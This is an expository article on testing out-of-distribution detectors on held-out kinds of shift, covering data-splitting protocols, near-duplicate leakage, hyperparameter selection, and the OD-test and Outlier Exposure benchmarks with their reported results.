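# Testing out-of-distribution detectors on kinds of shift they were not trained on

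## What the tests measure, and how the data are divided

An out-of-distribution detector is a program that flags inputs unlike a machine-learning model's training data. Inputs from the same distribution as the training data are called in-distribution (ID), and all others are out-of-distribution (OOD). Detectors are needed because a model gives an answer even when it has no basis for one. A classifier trained to recognize ten kinds of animal will label a photograph of a car as one of those ten, often with high confidence. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a survey by Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), gives the example of a self-driving car, which should raise an alarm and hand over control when it meets a scene unlike any in its training. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, by Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), gives the example of a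 traffic-sign reader built for the European market that encounters a Chinese sign.

Most detectors compute a score for the input and flag the input if the score is above a threshold, which is how *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark, defines them. One common score is the maximum softmax probability, the highest probability a classifier gives to any class, though for this score a low value counts as suspicious. Another is Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far the input's internal features lie from the nearest class average, adjusted for how widely the training data spread in each direction. Detectors that use either score are ID-only, since fitting them takes no OOD examples. A supervised detector is a classifier fitted on labelled examples of both ID and OOD inputs.

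Nobody can collect examples of an unforeseen shift, so developers fit a supervised detector on some shifts and hope it works on others. If the test examples come from the same sources as the fitting examples, a high score doesn't show whether it does. Some researchers therefore use a held-out protocol, in which they keep a whole dataset, attack type or task out of fitting and test on it. The protocol gap is the drop from a method's ordinary score to its held-out score.

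### Detecting shift, and detecting other things under shift

The two broad types of shift are covariate and semantic. In a covariate shift, the inputs change but the right answer for any given input does not. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a vision model that learned from daytime images and has to work at night. In a semantic shift, new classes appear for which the model has no correct label. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, treat the two as separate dimensions, so an input can show either or both.

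Researchers disagree about whether a detector should flag covariate shift. In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, a good system should recognise a blurry dog as a dog and not flag it. Yang and colleagues make an exception for high-risk uses such as medical imaging, where a model might, as a precaution, reject any input that departs from its training data. In practice, detectors do not distinguish the two types of shift very well. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) reports that methods meant to find new classes have relied mostly on covariate shift, and that they easily mistake a familiar class in an unfamiliar style for a new one.

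The detectors discussed so far detect the shift itself. Others have to detect something else, such as malice, error or deception, when the inputs have shifted. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier trained on the internal activations of a frozen model. Alain and Bengio introduced linear probes to predict image classes from the activations of vision networks, and Azaria and Mitchell later used the technique to predict whether a statement given to a language model is true. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts this history and the main objection to truth probes. Levinstein and Herrmann found that these probes fail even on inputs as simple as negated sentences, which suggests that they had picked up features that only correlated with truth in the training data.

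The two jobs can call for opposite answers. For example, a probe for malicious requests might be fitted on short prompts and then given a long, harmless conversation. A shift detector should flag the conversation because it is unlike the short prompts, but the malice probe should not flag it. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), on probes for Google's Gemini models, reports that activation probes perform poorly on long contexts and on conversations with many turns.

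Error prediction is closest to shift detection, and people often conflate the two. *TrustLoRA* (2025) defines failure detection to cover both, rejecting wrong answers on covariate-shifted inputs as well as anything from an unknown class. But a method can get better at one and worse at the other. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026), Li, Sha and colleagues trained the same image classifier twice on CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs in 100 classes, once in the ordinary way and once with CutMix, which pastes pieces of training images into one another. CutMix made it easier to tell handwritten digits from the ID photographs, but it also made the classifier's confidence less reliable for predicting its own mistakes on those photographs.

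### Two ways to score a detector

The most common measure is AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that the detector ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The positives are OOD inputs in shift detection and malicious inputs for a malice probe. Some papers multiply AUROC by 100. A value below 0.5 means the detector tends to rank negatives above positives, which does happen on new shifts.

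AUROC averages over all possible thresholds, but a working system has to use one. A second measure, the false positive rate at 95% detection (FPR@95), is therefore taken at the threshold where the detector catches 95% of the positives, and it gives the share of negatives flagged by mistake. Zhang and colleagues use it this way, with OOD inputs as the positives. Other authors set the threshold so that 95% of ID inputs pass, and report the share of OOD inputs that also pass. Lower is better in both versions, but they are different quantities with the same abbreviation, so it is worth checking which one a paper uses before comparing its results with those of other papers.

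### What a test can withhold

Every test of a fitted detector withholds something from training. A random split withholds only individual examples, assigning them to the training or test set by chance, so every source and every type of shift appears in both. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, consider this sufficient for measuring performance on in-distribution data. To test performance under shift, the evaluator has to choose what should differ between the training and test sets.

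A random split may not even keep individual test examples out of training, because collections contain near-duplicates. In *E-Waste-Bench* (2026), a set of photographs of data-centre hardware, 75% of the test images in a random split have a near-duplicate in training. Grouping near-duplicates first and assigning each whole group to either training or test prevents this. *E-Waste-Bench* computes a 64-bit fingerprint of each image and groups images whose fingerprints differ from that of a central image in at most 6 bits, which reduces the share to zero by construction.

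In *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks*, Larson and Leach (2026) measured how much such copies inflate accuracy. The benchmarks turn malicious software into greyscale pictures, one byte per pixel, which a classifier sorts into families or types. When they retrained standard classifiers on seven benchmarks with near-duplicates removed, accuracy fell by 3.7 to 10.5 percentage points on five of them, and the drop on the other two was not significant. The usual precaution, deleting files with identical hashes, did not help. MalNet-Tiny had already been filtered this way, but 14.9% of its test images were still identical to a training image pixel for pixel, because two different app packages can contain the same code. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which are often used in research on shift detection, have fewer copies, with 3.3% and 10% of their test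 images having a near-duplicate in training. These results concern ordinary classifiers, but a supervised detector is an ordinary classifier with two classes, so it is probably affected too.

Even with copies removed, the training and test sets can be linked more subtly, through examples from the same person, device or recording session. A model can then recognise the source without learning the class, as *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026) points out in an audit of the UCR archive, a large collection of time-series datasets. Researchers can prevent this by withholding all examples from the test source during training. In leave-one-dataset-out testing, the researcher sets aside each dataset in turn, trains on the rest and tests on the withheld one.

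*Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) gives a clear reason to withhold whole datasets. Its probes predict the proficiency of language learners from their essays. Exams set different topics at different levels, so a probe can do well by recognising the topic. The probe can still learn this shortcut when a whole collection of essays is withheld, but the shortcut no longer helps at test time. *Latent Undertow* (2026) withheld each of 29 datasets in turn from probes for the intent behind a prompt. The standard deviation of accuracy was 0.25 to 0.30 across withheld datasets, compared with about 0.01 across ordinary random folds. The choice of withheld dataset mattered more than the design of the probe. An average over a handful of datasets is therefore unreliable, and the spread deserves as much attention as the mean.

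A stricter test withholds a type of shift or attack from training entirely, even if several datasets contain it. *Empirical Evaluation of Machine Learning for Cloud Cryptojacking Detection* (2026) compared two ways of dividing NSL-KDD, a collection of network traffic with labelled intrusions. In the random split, the test set contains only attack types that also occur in training. The official test file adds new types, and the same models' accuracy dropped to between 0.77 and 0.80 on that file. The paper attributes the whole drop to the new attacks because the rest of the pipeline stayed fixed. That seems slightly too strong, because a separate test file can also differ in its mix of familiar traffic.

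The negatives also need to be divided carefully. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) withheld seven families of attack one at a time, each time also withholding the harmless sessions from the same host machines. Otherwise, a detector could learn what harmless activity looks like on a particular machine, and its test score would partly reflect familiarity with that machine.

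The most extreme split withholds an entire task. Researchers might train a probe for errors on a language model's answers to trivia questions, then test it on the model's answers to mathematics problems. The inputs and their source both change, and the kind of error may change too. An error in recalling a date may leave quite different traces in the activations from a dropped minus sign.

The tests generally get harder as they move from single examples to near-duplicate groups, then to datasets, types and tasks. But a new dataset that resembles nothing in the fitting set can easily be harder than a new attack type that differs only slightly from an old one.

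Withholding a dataset does not necessarily withhold a type of shift, because several datasets can represent the same type. In the CIFAR benchmarks of Zhang and colleagues, the OOD test sets include both MNIST (handwritten digits) and SVHN (photographed house numbers). If a researcher fits a detector on one and tests it on the other, the dataset is new, but the detector has already been fitted to digits. Test data can also contain new classes but come from the same source as the tuning data. The same benchmark sensibly requires that outliers used for tuning share no classes with the test outliers. But for ImageNet, the standard large collection of labelled photographs, the tuning outliers are 1,763 images set aside from OpenImage-O, and the rest of OpenImage-O serves as a test set. A detector tuned on those images could benefit from peculiarities in how OpenImage-O was collected. *Beyond Binary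 Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) stresses that shifts of the same type differ considerably, so "tested on covariate shift" could mean tested on blur, fog or some other change.

### Choosing the settings

Even with a proper held-out protocol, test data can leak in if someone uses it to choose settings such as the layer a probe uses, how strongly to regularise it and when to stop training. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) sets out three rules for which data to use when making these choices. The paper studies classifiers trained on several domains, such as photographs and sketches, and tested on an unseen one, but the rules apply directly to out-of-distribution detectors.

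- Training-domain validation: set aside part of each training domain, pool the parts, and keep the settings that score best on the pool. This makes sense if the test domain resembles the training domains.
- Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation: train repeatedly, each time leaving out one training domain and scoring on it. Keep the settings with the best average, and retrain on all the training domains. Here the assumption is that training and test domains are draws from one common population of domains.
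- Test-domain validation, or "oracle" selection: keep the settings that score best on data from the test domain itself.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider oracle selection a valid way to benchmark, because the test domain is unavailable in real use. They still report its results, labeled as oracle selection, but they allowed each algorithm only 20 evaluations on the test domain.

The choice of selection rule affects the measured accuracy. Plain training, which minimises the average error over all the training data, reached a mean accuracy of 67.0% across seven collections under training-domain validation, 63.8% under leave-one-domain-out and 68.9% under the oracle. Leave-one-domain-out is the closest of the three to the real problem, but it came last mostly because of a single collection, Colored MNIST, where the link between a digit's colour and its label changes from domain to domain.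 Accuracy on that collection fell from 52.0% under training-domain validation to 34.2% under leave-one-domain-out. Colored MNIST has only three domains, so with one kept for testing and another left out for selection, only one remains to train on.

The rule for picking settings can also change how the methods rank. Invariant risk minimisation, a technique that looks for features whose relation to the label stays the same in every domain, scored below plain training under training-domain validation (66.0 against 67.0) but slightly above it under the oracle (69.2 against 68.9). Changing only this rule raised the technique's accuracy on Colored MNIST from 51.8% to 70.2%.

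Researchers still report oracle results. *HAROOD* (2025), a benchmark for recognising human activities from sensor data, reports them alongside results from training-domain validation and warns that they are optimistic. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) recommends using several test domains at once, because it is harder to tune settings to many domains than to one. In shift detection, Zhang and colleagues observe that several well-known early methods were tuned on the test outliers. A probe study that tries every layer and reports the one that does best on the withheld dataset is also tuning on test data, even if no withheld examples were used to fit the probe.

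### An example in two dimensions

A small calculation shows why supervised detectors fail on new shifts, and why using ID-only detectors instead has drawbacks. Suppose a model's internal state consists of two numbers. ID inputs scatter around the point (0, 0), with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1 in each coordinate. Three shifts each move the centre by 3 units without changing the noise: A to (3, 0), B to (0, 3) and C to (−3, 0).

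A linear probe for shift computes a weighted sum of the two numbers. When fitted on ID data and A, it puts all its weight on the first coordinate, because the second carries no information about A. The difference between the scores of a random A input and a random ID input then has mean 3 and standard deviation √2, so the AUROC is Φ(3/√2) = 0.983, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The AUROC would also be 0.983 on fresh examples of A, so a random split would not reveal that the probe fails on other shifts. On B, the first coordinate has the same distribution as on ID data, so the AUROC is 0.5. On C, the AUROC is 0.017, because the probe usually rates C inputs as more normal than ID inputs.

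Fitting on more shifts helps less than one might hope. With A and B together, the best direction is the diagonal between them. Each of their centres lies only 3/√2 ≈ 2.12 units along it, which gives an AUROC of Φ(1.5) = 0.933 on both and 0.067 on C. The AUROC on A falls only slightly, but the false positive rate at 95% detection rises from about 9% to about 32%. Adding C to the fitting data makes the probe worse, because A and C lie in opposite directions and cancel. The probe then uses only the second coordinate, so it detects B but misses A and C.

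| Detector | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe fitted on A | 0.983 | 0.500 | 0.017 |
| Linear probe fitted on A and B | 0.933 | 0.933 | 0.067 |
| Linear probe fitted on A, B and C | 0.500 | 0.983 | 0.500 |
| Distance from the ID mean | 0.947 | 0.947 | 0.947 |
| The same distance, with 1,000 noisy dimensions | 0.556 | 0.556 | 0.556 |

A curved boundary could enclose the ID data on three sides and catch all three shifts, but the fitting data would not determine how it should treat a fourth shift at (0, −3). The important quantity is the angle θ between the old shifts and the new one. In *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, Lee and Kang (2026) give a formula for linear scores in which the gap equals the length of the new shift multiplied by (1 − cos θ).

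Distance from the ID mean avoids the problem because it has no preferred direction. Its AUROC is 1 − ½e^(−9/4) = 0.947 on A, B and C, and on any other shift of the same length. It scores less than four points below the specialised probe on A, and it also works on the other shifts. However, it detects only shift, so if B stands for harmless prompts in a new language, a high score on B correctly indicates a shift but would be a false alarm for anyone looking for malice.

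The distance score performs much worse as the number of dimensions grows, because it weights every coordinate equally. If the shift still has length 3 but the model's state has 1,000 coordinates, each with unit noise, the squared distance of an ID input from the mean averages 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 45. The shift adds only 9 to that average, so the AUROC falls to about 0.56. A probe fitted on enough examples of A would still score 0.983 on A, because it learns to ignore the 999 coordinates that the shift does not affect.

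The same handicap appears in measurements on real networks, although their features are not uniform noise and 0.56 does not predict the score of any actual detector. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) restricted Mahalanobis distance in four ImageNet classifiers to the feature directions most useful for the OOD dataset being tested. This raised its AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But choosing those directions requires examples from the OOD dataset, and in one of the classifiers the directions that helped with one such dataset hurt detection of the others, which is the same difficulty the linear probe had. Sometimes no useful directions exist. Li and colleagues trained a small network to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Mahalanobis distance scored 0.537, because the training had not required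 any feature that separates dogs from cats.

Theoretical results support this. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang and Li (2024) prove that in several settings no learning method can guarantee good detection. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) proves a "no free lunch" theorem, which states that if ID and OOD data may fall freely among a rich enough family of separate regions, no single method works for every arrangement. Fang and Li add that the conditions behind their negative results may not hold in practice, and they identify some settings where detection is learnable.

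## OD-test: adding a third dataset to the evaluation

In 2018, researchers usually tested a shift detector with two datasets, one of ID images and one of outliers (OOD images). They tuned the detector on some of the outliers and scored it on the rest. In *Does Your Model Know the Digit 6 Is Not a Cat?* (2018), Shafaei, Schmidt and Little argued that this makes the test too easy, because a detector can do well by learning what those outliers look like. They proposed OD-test, which adds a third dataset, and published the work in 2019 as *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*.

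### The procedure

OD-test treats every detector as a reject function, a rule that returns 1 for images it rejects as OOD and 0 for images it accepts. The researcher needs a source dataset, which supplies the ID images and has separate training, validation and test parts, and a collection of outlier datasets. The procedure is then:

1. Use the source's training part to produce a family of reject functions. For a softmax threshold, this means training an image classifier. The family is every rule of the form "reject if the maximum softmax probability is below τ", with one rule for each value of τ.
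2. Take one outlier dataset for validation, and choose the function in the family that best separates it from the source's validation part.
3. Test that function on the source's test part together with a different outlier dataset, and record the accuracy.

The researcher repeats steps 2 and 3 for every ordered pair of different outlier datasets, using the first for validation and the second as the target, then averages the results. Using the same outlier dataset for both would give the older two-dataset test.

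Shafaei and colleagues used six source datasets: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet (64-pixel photographs in 200 classes) and STL-10 (96-pixel photographs in 10 classes). Each also served as an outlier dataset for the others, alongside NotMNIST (letters in various fonts) and two kinds of random noise. They resized the outliers to match the source and removed any classes the two had in common. This left 46 pairs of datasets for the two-dataset test and 308 triplets for OD-test. These totals would fit four sources having eight usable outlier datasets and two having seven, presumably because CIFAR-10 and STL-10 share nearly all their classes. They ran every method on all 308 triplets, about 10,000 experiments in total.

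The score is accuracy on equal numbers of ID and OOD images, so guessing gives 50%. Shafaei and colleagues chose accuracy over AUROC partly because it requires a threshold for each method. OD-test uses outliers to set that threshold, so none of the methods they compared is fully ID-only, including the softmax threshold, which computes its score without outliers. They describe a version of the procedure for detectors that use no outliers, but did not test any such detectors.

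### A binary classifier on a third dataset

The most direct supervised detector is a neural network trained to distinguish the source dataset from the validation outliers. Shafaei and colleagues built two versions, one using VGG-16 and one using ResNet-50, both standard image networks. Both reached near-perfect accuracy after a few passes through the data, including on new images from the same two datasets. On a third dataset, each version's average accuracy was 68%, about 30 points lower than on the original two.

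Even the 68% score overstates how well the classifier detects outliers, since a function that accepts every image scores 50% on a balanced test. The classifier's near-perfect score on the first two datasets suggests that it still accepted almost all the ID images. If so, it caught only about 36% of the new outliers.

A network needs only one reliable difference between two datasets to separate them. For example, if the source is CIFAR-10 and the validation outliers are MNIST digits, it could check whether the image is in colour. It would then accept Tiny ImageNet photographs, which are also in colour. The linear probe in the two-dimensional example failed in the same way when it was fitted on shift A and tested on shift B.

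### How the other methods compared

The other methods fit far less to the validation outliers. Most compute a score from the source data alone and use the outliers to choose a cutoff and perhaps one or two other settings.

| Method | What it scores | What it fits on the validation outliers |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax threshold | Maximum softmax probability | A cutoff |
| ODIN | The same, after rescaling the outputs and altering the image slightly | A cutoff, a temperature and a step size |
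| MC-Dropout, DeepEnsemble | Entropy of a prediction averaged over several runs or networks | A cutoff |
| Autoencoder | Error in reconstructing the image | A centre and a cutoff |
| PixelCNN++ | Estimated likelihood of the image | A cutoff |
| Nearest neighbours | Distances to the k nearest training images | k weights and a cutoff |
| ScoreSVM | The classifier's outputs before softmax | One weight per class and a cutoff |
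| Binary classifier | The pixels | Every weight in the network |

ODIN did best on the larger and more varied images. It divides the classifier's outputs by a constant, called the temperature, and nudges each pixel to raise the top class's probability, which tends to rise more for ID images than for OOD images. ODIN's average accuracy still stayed below 80%, and all the methods scored roughly 60% to 78% on the high-dimensional datasets. *Generalized ODIN* (Hsu, 2020) cited the comparison as further confirmation of ODIN's performance. That is a fair reading of the ranking, but Shafaei and colleagues concluded that no method was suitable out of the box for high-dimensional images.

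Nearest neighbours did surprisingly well for a simple method. Using the raw-pixel distance to a single nearest neighbour beat the softmax threshold and DeepEnsemble on average, and the number of neighbours made little difference. This method matched or beat every other method on small greyscale images, but its performance quickly approached chance on high-dimensional images. Distances in the internal representation of an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and reconstruct images, worked worse than distances between pixels. Thresholding the autoencoder's reconstruction error was nearly perfect with MNIST as the source, but its performance also declined quickly on more complex images.

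The two methods based on disagreement between predictions, MC-Dropout and DeepEnsemble, did worse than ScoreSVM, which needs only one network and one run. MC-Dropout switches off random parts of a network on each of seven runs, and DeepEnsemble trains five networks separately. The ResNet networks were more accurate classifiers on average than the VGG networks, but the softmax threshold, ScoreSVM and ODIN all detected outliers better with VGG. Almost every method also did much worse when the source data was more varied. CIFAR-100 was harder than CIFAR-10, which has the same image size and number of images but 10 classes instead of 100.

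PixelCNN++ had the most puzzling result, scoring below chance in some settings. It predicts each pixel from the previous ones, which gives a likelihood for the whole image, and it should assign unusual images a low likelihood. Shafaei and colleagues suspected that the model's estimates are reliable only near its training data, and they assumed that a perfect density estimator would solve the problem.

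Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, dispute that assumption. A probability density depends on how the data are encoded. If an invertible function f re-encodes an image x, the new density is p(x) divided by the absolute value of the Jacobian determinant of f, which measures how much f stretches space around x. Under weak assumptions, some f spreads the data evenly over a cube, where every point has density 1 and no density cutoff can separate outliers from other images, even though the images still contain the same information. Low density therefore indicates an outlier only if the chosen encoding suits the task. Better density estimation might well have improved PixelCNN++'s score, but it could not have guaranteed success.

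### Freedom to fit the outliers

Shafaei and colleagues also proposed that the more freedom a method has when fitting the validation outliers, the more its two-dataset score overstates its accuracy on new ones. Fitting a softmax threshold only moves the cutoff, because the source classifier has already fixed the ranking of images. The binary classifier can learn a completely new ranking, so it can benefit most from the particular outliers it is given. The two-dataset test can therefore rank the wrong method first as well as overstate every score.

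The explanation is plausible, but it covers two different failures, and accuracy doesn't show which one occurred. The cutoff can be in the wrong place, or the score can rank new outliers badly. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) gives an example that isolates the first failure. It uses ODIN with CIFAR-10 as the ID data and compares a cutoff that flags 5% of ID images with one tuned on CIFAR-100 as validation outliers.

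| | Tiny ImageNet | SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.991 | 0.899 |
| Outliers missed, cutoff set on ID data | 4.3% | 50.9% |
| Outliers missed, cutoff tuned on CIFAR-100 | 0.5% | 17.0% |
| Balanced accuracy, cutoff set on ID data | 95.4% | 72.0% |
| Balanced accuracy, cutoff tuned on CIFAR-100 | 90.0% | 81.7% |

The tuned cutoff flags 19.6% of ID images, so accuracy falls by about 5 points on Tiny ImageNet and rises by about 10 on SVHN. Changing the cutoff does not change ODIN's ranking of the images, so its AUROC stays the same. For any method that fits only a cutoff, the whole OD-test gap comes from the choice of cutoff and would disappear if the measure were AUROC. The binary classifier's gap may not disappear, because it learns the ranking itself from the outliers.

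Techapanurak, Suganuma and Okatani (2019), in *Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Softmax of Scaled Cosine Similarity*, reran the three-dataset test with AUROC and more outlier datasets. ODIN's scores still depended heavily on the dataset used for tuning, as did those of a Mahalanobis detector that learns how to combine several layers. Apparently, even a little tuning can cause this dependence if it changes how a detector ranks inputs. Techapanurak and colleagues were promoting their own detector, which needs no tuning, but the variation they found in the other two doesn't depend on how good theirs is.

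"Freedom" can also mean either the number of values a method fits or the kind of information it can use. The binary classifier has far more weights than the softmax threshold, and it can also respond to any feature of the image. OD-test does not vary one while holding the other fixed. Lee and Kang did so in 2026 and found that parameter count did not drive the gap. More freedom also does not always make a detector worse on new outliers. ScoreSVM fits up to 200 weights, but it beat DeepEnsemble, which fits only a cutoff.

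### What the averages leave out

OD-test always scores a detector on an outlier dataset it was not fitted on, but the type of shift is often not new. The outlier datasets fall roughly into three groups: small greyscale pictures, colour photographs and noise. If CIFAR-10 and STL-10 are the excluded pair, about a quarter of the 308 triplets take the validation and target outliers from the same group. For example, a detector might be fitted on uniform noise and tested on Gaussian noise. If the binary classifier scored 100% on all of those triplets, its overall average of 68% would imply an average of about 57% on the rest. The real split is probably less extreme, but 68% may overstate how well the classifier handles a shift unlike the one it was fitted on.

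Techapanurak and colleagues' results follow the same pattern. When the target was Fashion-MNIST, the Mahalanobis detector did best after tuning on MNIST or NotMNIST, which are also small greyscale pictures. For a resized version of Tiny ImageNet, the best tuning sets included two collections of photographs, though Gaussian noise also worked well.

OD-test omits some important shifts. Shafaei and colleagues define OOD broadly enough to include a familiar object from an unfamiliar viewpoint, but they removed shared classes from the outliers, so the test contains no blurred, restyled or rotated versions of known classes. It measures how well detectors recognise new content, which usually also differs greatly from the ID data in colour, texture or resolution. Resizing can add another clue, because a 32-pixel photograph enlarged to 96 pixels looks blurry. Such clues can raise a detector's score.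 Techapanurak and colleagues noticed that two outlier datasets distributed with ODIN's code, neither of them used in OD-test, had a black frame around every image. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, removing the frame from one of them lowered ODIN's AUROC from 0.945 to 0.885.

A different choice of datasets can nearly reverse the ranking of detectors. In *A Benchmark of Medical Out of Distribution Detection*, Cao, Huang and colleagues (2020) reused the OD-test code on chest X-rays, photographs of the retina and microscope slides. They found that the best methods were "almost opposite" to those in OD-test. The binary classifier, here trained on the features of an existing medical classifier, had the best average accuracy, and they recommended it as the default for medical images.

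They attribute the reversal to the data and tasks, but the procedure also differed in ways that probably helped the binary classifier. They sorted outliers into unrelated images, badly prepared images and unseen diseases, and always fitted and tested within the same category. For unrelated images, they fitted each method on three outlier datasets at once, which they suspect gave the classifier a more stable boundary. The gap between the top four methods narrowed quickly as they added datasets, an early hint that training on broad collections of outliers might help. The methods still could not reliably detect unseen diseases, and on chest X-rays none did significantly better than chance.

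The 50/50 balance makes the scores easy to compare, but real inputs are rarely half OOD. If 1 in 100 inputs came from Tiny ImageNet and the rest from CIFAR-10, ODIN with the cutoff tuned on CIFAR-100 would flag nearly all of the 100 outliers in 10,000 inputs, but also about 1,900 ID images. Only around 5% of the flagged inputs would be OOD, even though its balanced accuracy would still be 90%. Shafaei and colleagues leave it to whoever deploys the detector to consider how common outliers are and how much each kind of error matters. That is reasonable for a benchmark, but a method that scores best at equal proportions may not do so when outliers are rare.

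### The ranking since 2018

The OD-test scores describe classifiers and detectors from 2018, and their ranking has not held in later tests. In the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, ODIN did worse than the plain softmax threshold with CIFAR-10 as the ID data. On similar-looking photographs of other objects, ODIN's AUROC was 0.829 and the softmax score's was 0.880. On more distant outliers, such as digits and textures, they were 0.880 and 0.907. *RankOOD* (2025) lists a wider gap in false positive rates at 95% detection for the same ID data, with 76% for ODIN and 48% for the softmax score on the similar-looking photographs. On ImageNet, ODIN is ahead on the distant outliers and slightly behind on the closer ones.

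Nearest-neighbour methods did better once researchers compared learned features instead of pixels. Shafaei and colleagues had suggested learning a representation in which distances would be more useful. In Zhang and colleagues' later benchmark, a method that measures distances between a classifier's internal features had the highest AUROC on the similar-looking photographs, 0.906, among 20 detectors that leave the classifier unchanged. It did much less well on ImageNet, and no method was best everywhere. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) reports that the best choice also varies among newer detectors built on models that match images with text. It changes with the ID dataset, and also when only the underlying model changes.

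Later benchmarks adopted only part of OD-test's procedure. Zhang and colleagues keep tuning and test outliers apart, but they use one designated validation set for each benchmark instead of cycling through several. This takes much less computation and makes results easier to compare. However, researchers cannot tell from a single validation set how much a detector's score would have changed with a different one, and Techapanurak and colleagues found that scores vary greatly with this choice.

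## Outlier Exposure: training on many outliers and testing on others

The binary classifier in OD-test was fitted with only one outlier dataset, so it could succeed by learning whatever set that dataset apart from the ID images. A large and varied collection of outliers leaves fewer such shortcuts. If the outliers include animals, buildings, food and printed text, no single colour or texture separates all of them from the ID images, and the network may have to learn what the ID images have in common. This is the strongest argument for supervised detection, and Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) tested it in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*.

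### The training loss

Outlier Exposure usually starts from a trained classifier and trains it further on labelled ID images and unlabelled outliers together. For images, it minimises

E_ID[−log f_y(x)] + λ · E_out[H(U, f(x′))]

Here f(x) is the classifier's list of class probabilities, f_y(x) is the probability of the correct class, x′ is an outlier, U is the uniform distribution over the K classes and λ is a weight. The ID term is the ordinary classification loss. The outlier term is a cross-entropy, −(1/K) Σ log f_k(x′), which is smallest when the classifier gives every class the same probability. With ten classes, the outlier term is 2.30 if every class gets 0.1, and 6.12 if one class gets 0.99 and the other nine share the rest equally.

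The detector still flags images with a low maximum softmax probability, but the network has now been trained to make less confident predictions on outliers. The extra training raised the classification error on CIFAR-10 only slightly, from 5.16% to 5.27%. Hendrycks and colleagues also tried giving the classifier a "reject" class for outliers, an approach closer to OD-test's binary classifier, but it detected new outliers less well.

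### How they kept the outliers apart

Hendrycks and colleagues used separate outliers for training, for choosing λ and for testing. When the ID data was CIFAR or SVHN, they trained on outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a huge collection from the web, after removing images that also appear in CIFAR. For Tiny ImageNet and Places365 (photographs of 365 kinds of scene), they used the about 22,000 classes of ImageNet-22K, minus the 1,000 in standard ImageNet. They chose λ on artificial outliers, such as uniform noise and ID images with shuffled patches or inverted colours. The test outliers came from eight or nine other sources for each ID dataset, and they did not tune the detector on any of them.

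| ID dataset | Average AUROC, before → after | Test outliers with the lowest AUROC after training | AUROC on those, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.980 → 1.000 | Icons and emojis | 0.964 → 0.998 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.893 → 0.978 | CIFAR-100 | 0.879 → 0.933 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.731 → 0.879 | CIFAR-10 | 0.754 → 0.757 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.649 → 0.922 | Random black-or-white noise | 0.620 → 0.651 |
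| Places365 | 0.665 → 0.906 | 69 other kinds of scene | 0.615 → 0.631 |

These were large gains for 2018, and text classifiers improved too. With Wikipedia sentences as training outliers, the average AUROC of a film-review classifier rose from 0.616 to 0.893. But the method did almost nothing in some cases, which the averages don't show. Two of the three smallest gains in the right-hand column are for test outliers that closely resemble the ID data, and these are probably the outliers users would most like help with.

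The experiments also don't measure a protocol gap, because Hendrycks and colleagues compared Outlier Exposure with the same classifier before exposure, not with a detector trained on the test outliers. The results show that training on many outliers improves detection over training on none, but not how much worse detection is when the test outliers are held out of training.

The variety of the outliers mattered more than their number. Training on 50,000 of the tiny images worked nearly as well as training on more, whereas the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 hardly helped a CIFAR-100 classifier detect outliers. Artificial outliers helped even less. When they were ID images with added noise, the network quickly memorised the noise pattern and detected new outliers no better than before.

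### The retest at larger scale

In *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, Wang, Vaze and Han retested Outlier Exposure on small and large benchmarks. On the small benchmark, which used CIFAR-10 as the ID data and 300,000 random web images as outliers, it raised the average AUROC of the maximum softmax probability on six OOD datasets from 0.934 to 0.986.

Those six datasets differ from CIFAR-10 in both content and style, so the result does not show which difference the detector uses. The larger benchmark tests the two separately. It tests covariate shift with ImageNet-C (known classes with noise, blur and other corruptions) and ImageNet-R (known classes as drawings, sculptures and other art). It tests semantic shift with new classes from the same broad collections, such as unfamiliar bird species for a bird classifier, and splits them into easy and hard groups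 by how closely they resemble the known classes.

The table gives AUROC for a ResNet-50 with the maximum logit score, the classifier's largest output before softmax. Each pair gives the values for easy and hard classes. Wang and colleagues tried two outlier collections, Places (scene photographs) and YFCC15M (web photographs).

| Test data | Ordinary training | Outliers from Places | Outliers from YFCC15M |
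|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | 0.679 | 0.618 | 0.641 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.867 | 0.805 | 0.820 |
| New ImageNet classes | 0.803 / 0.751 | 0.824 / 0.756 | 0.794 / 0.726 |
| New bird species | 0.883 / 0.793 | 0.792 / 0.738 | 0.752 / 0.703 |
| New car models | 0.940 / 0.822 | 0.910 / 0.787 | 0.840 / 0.713 |
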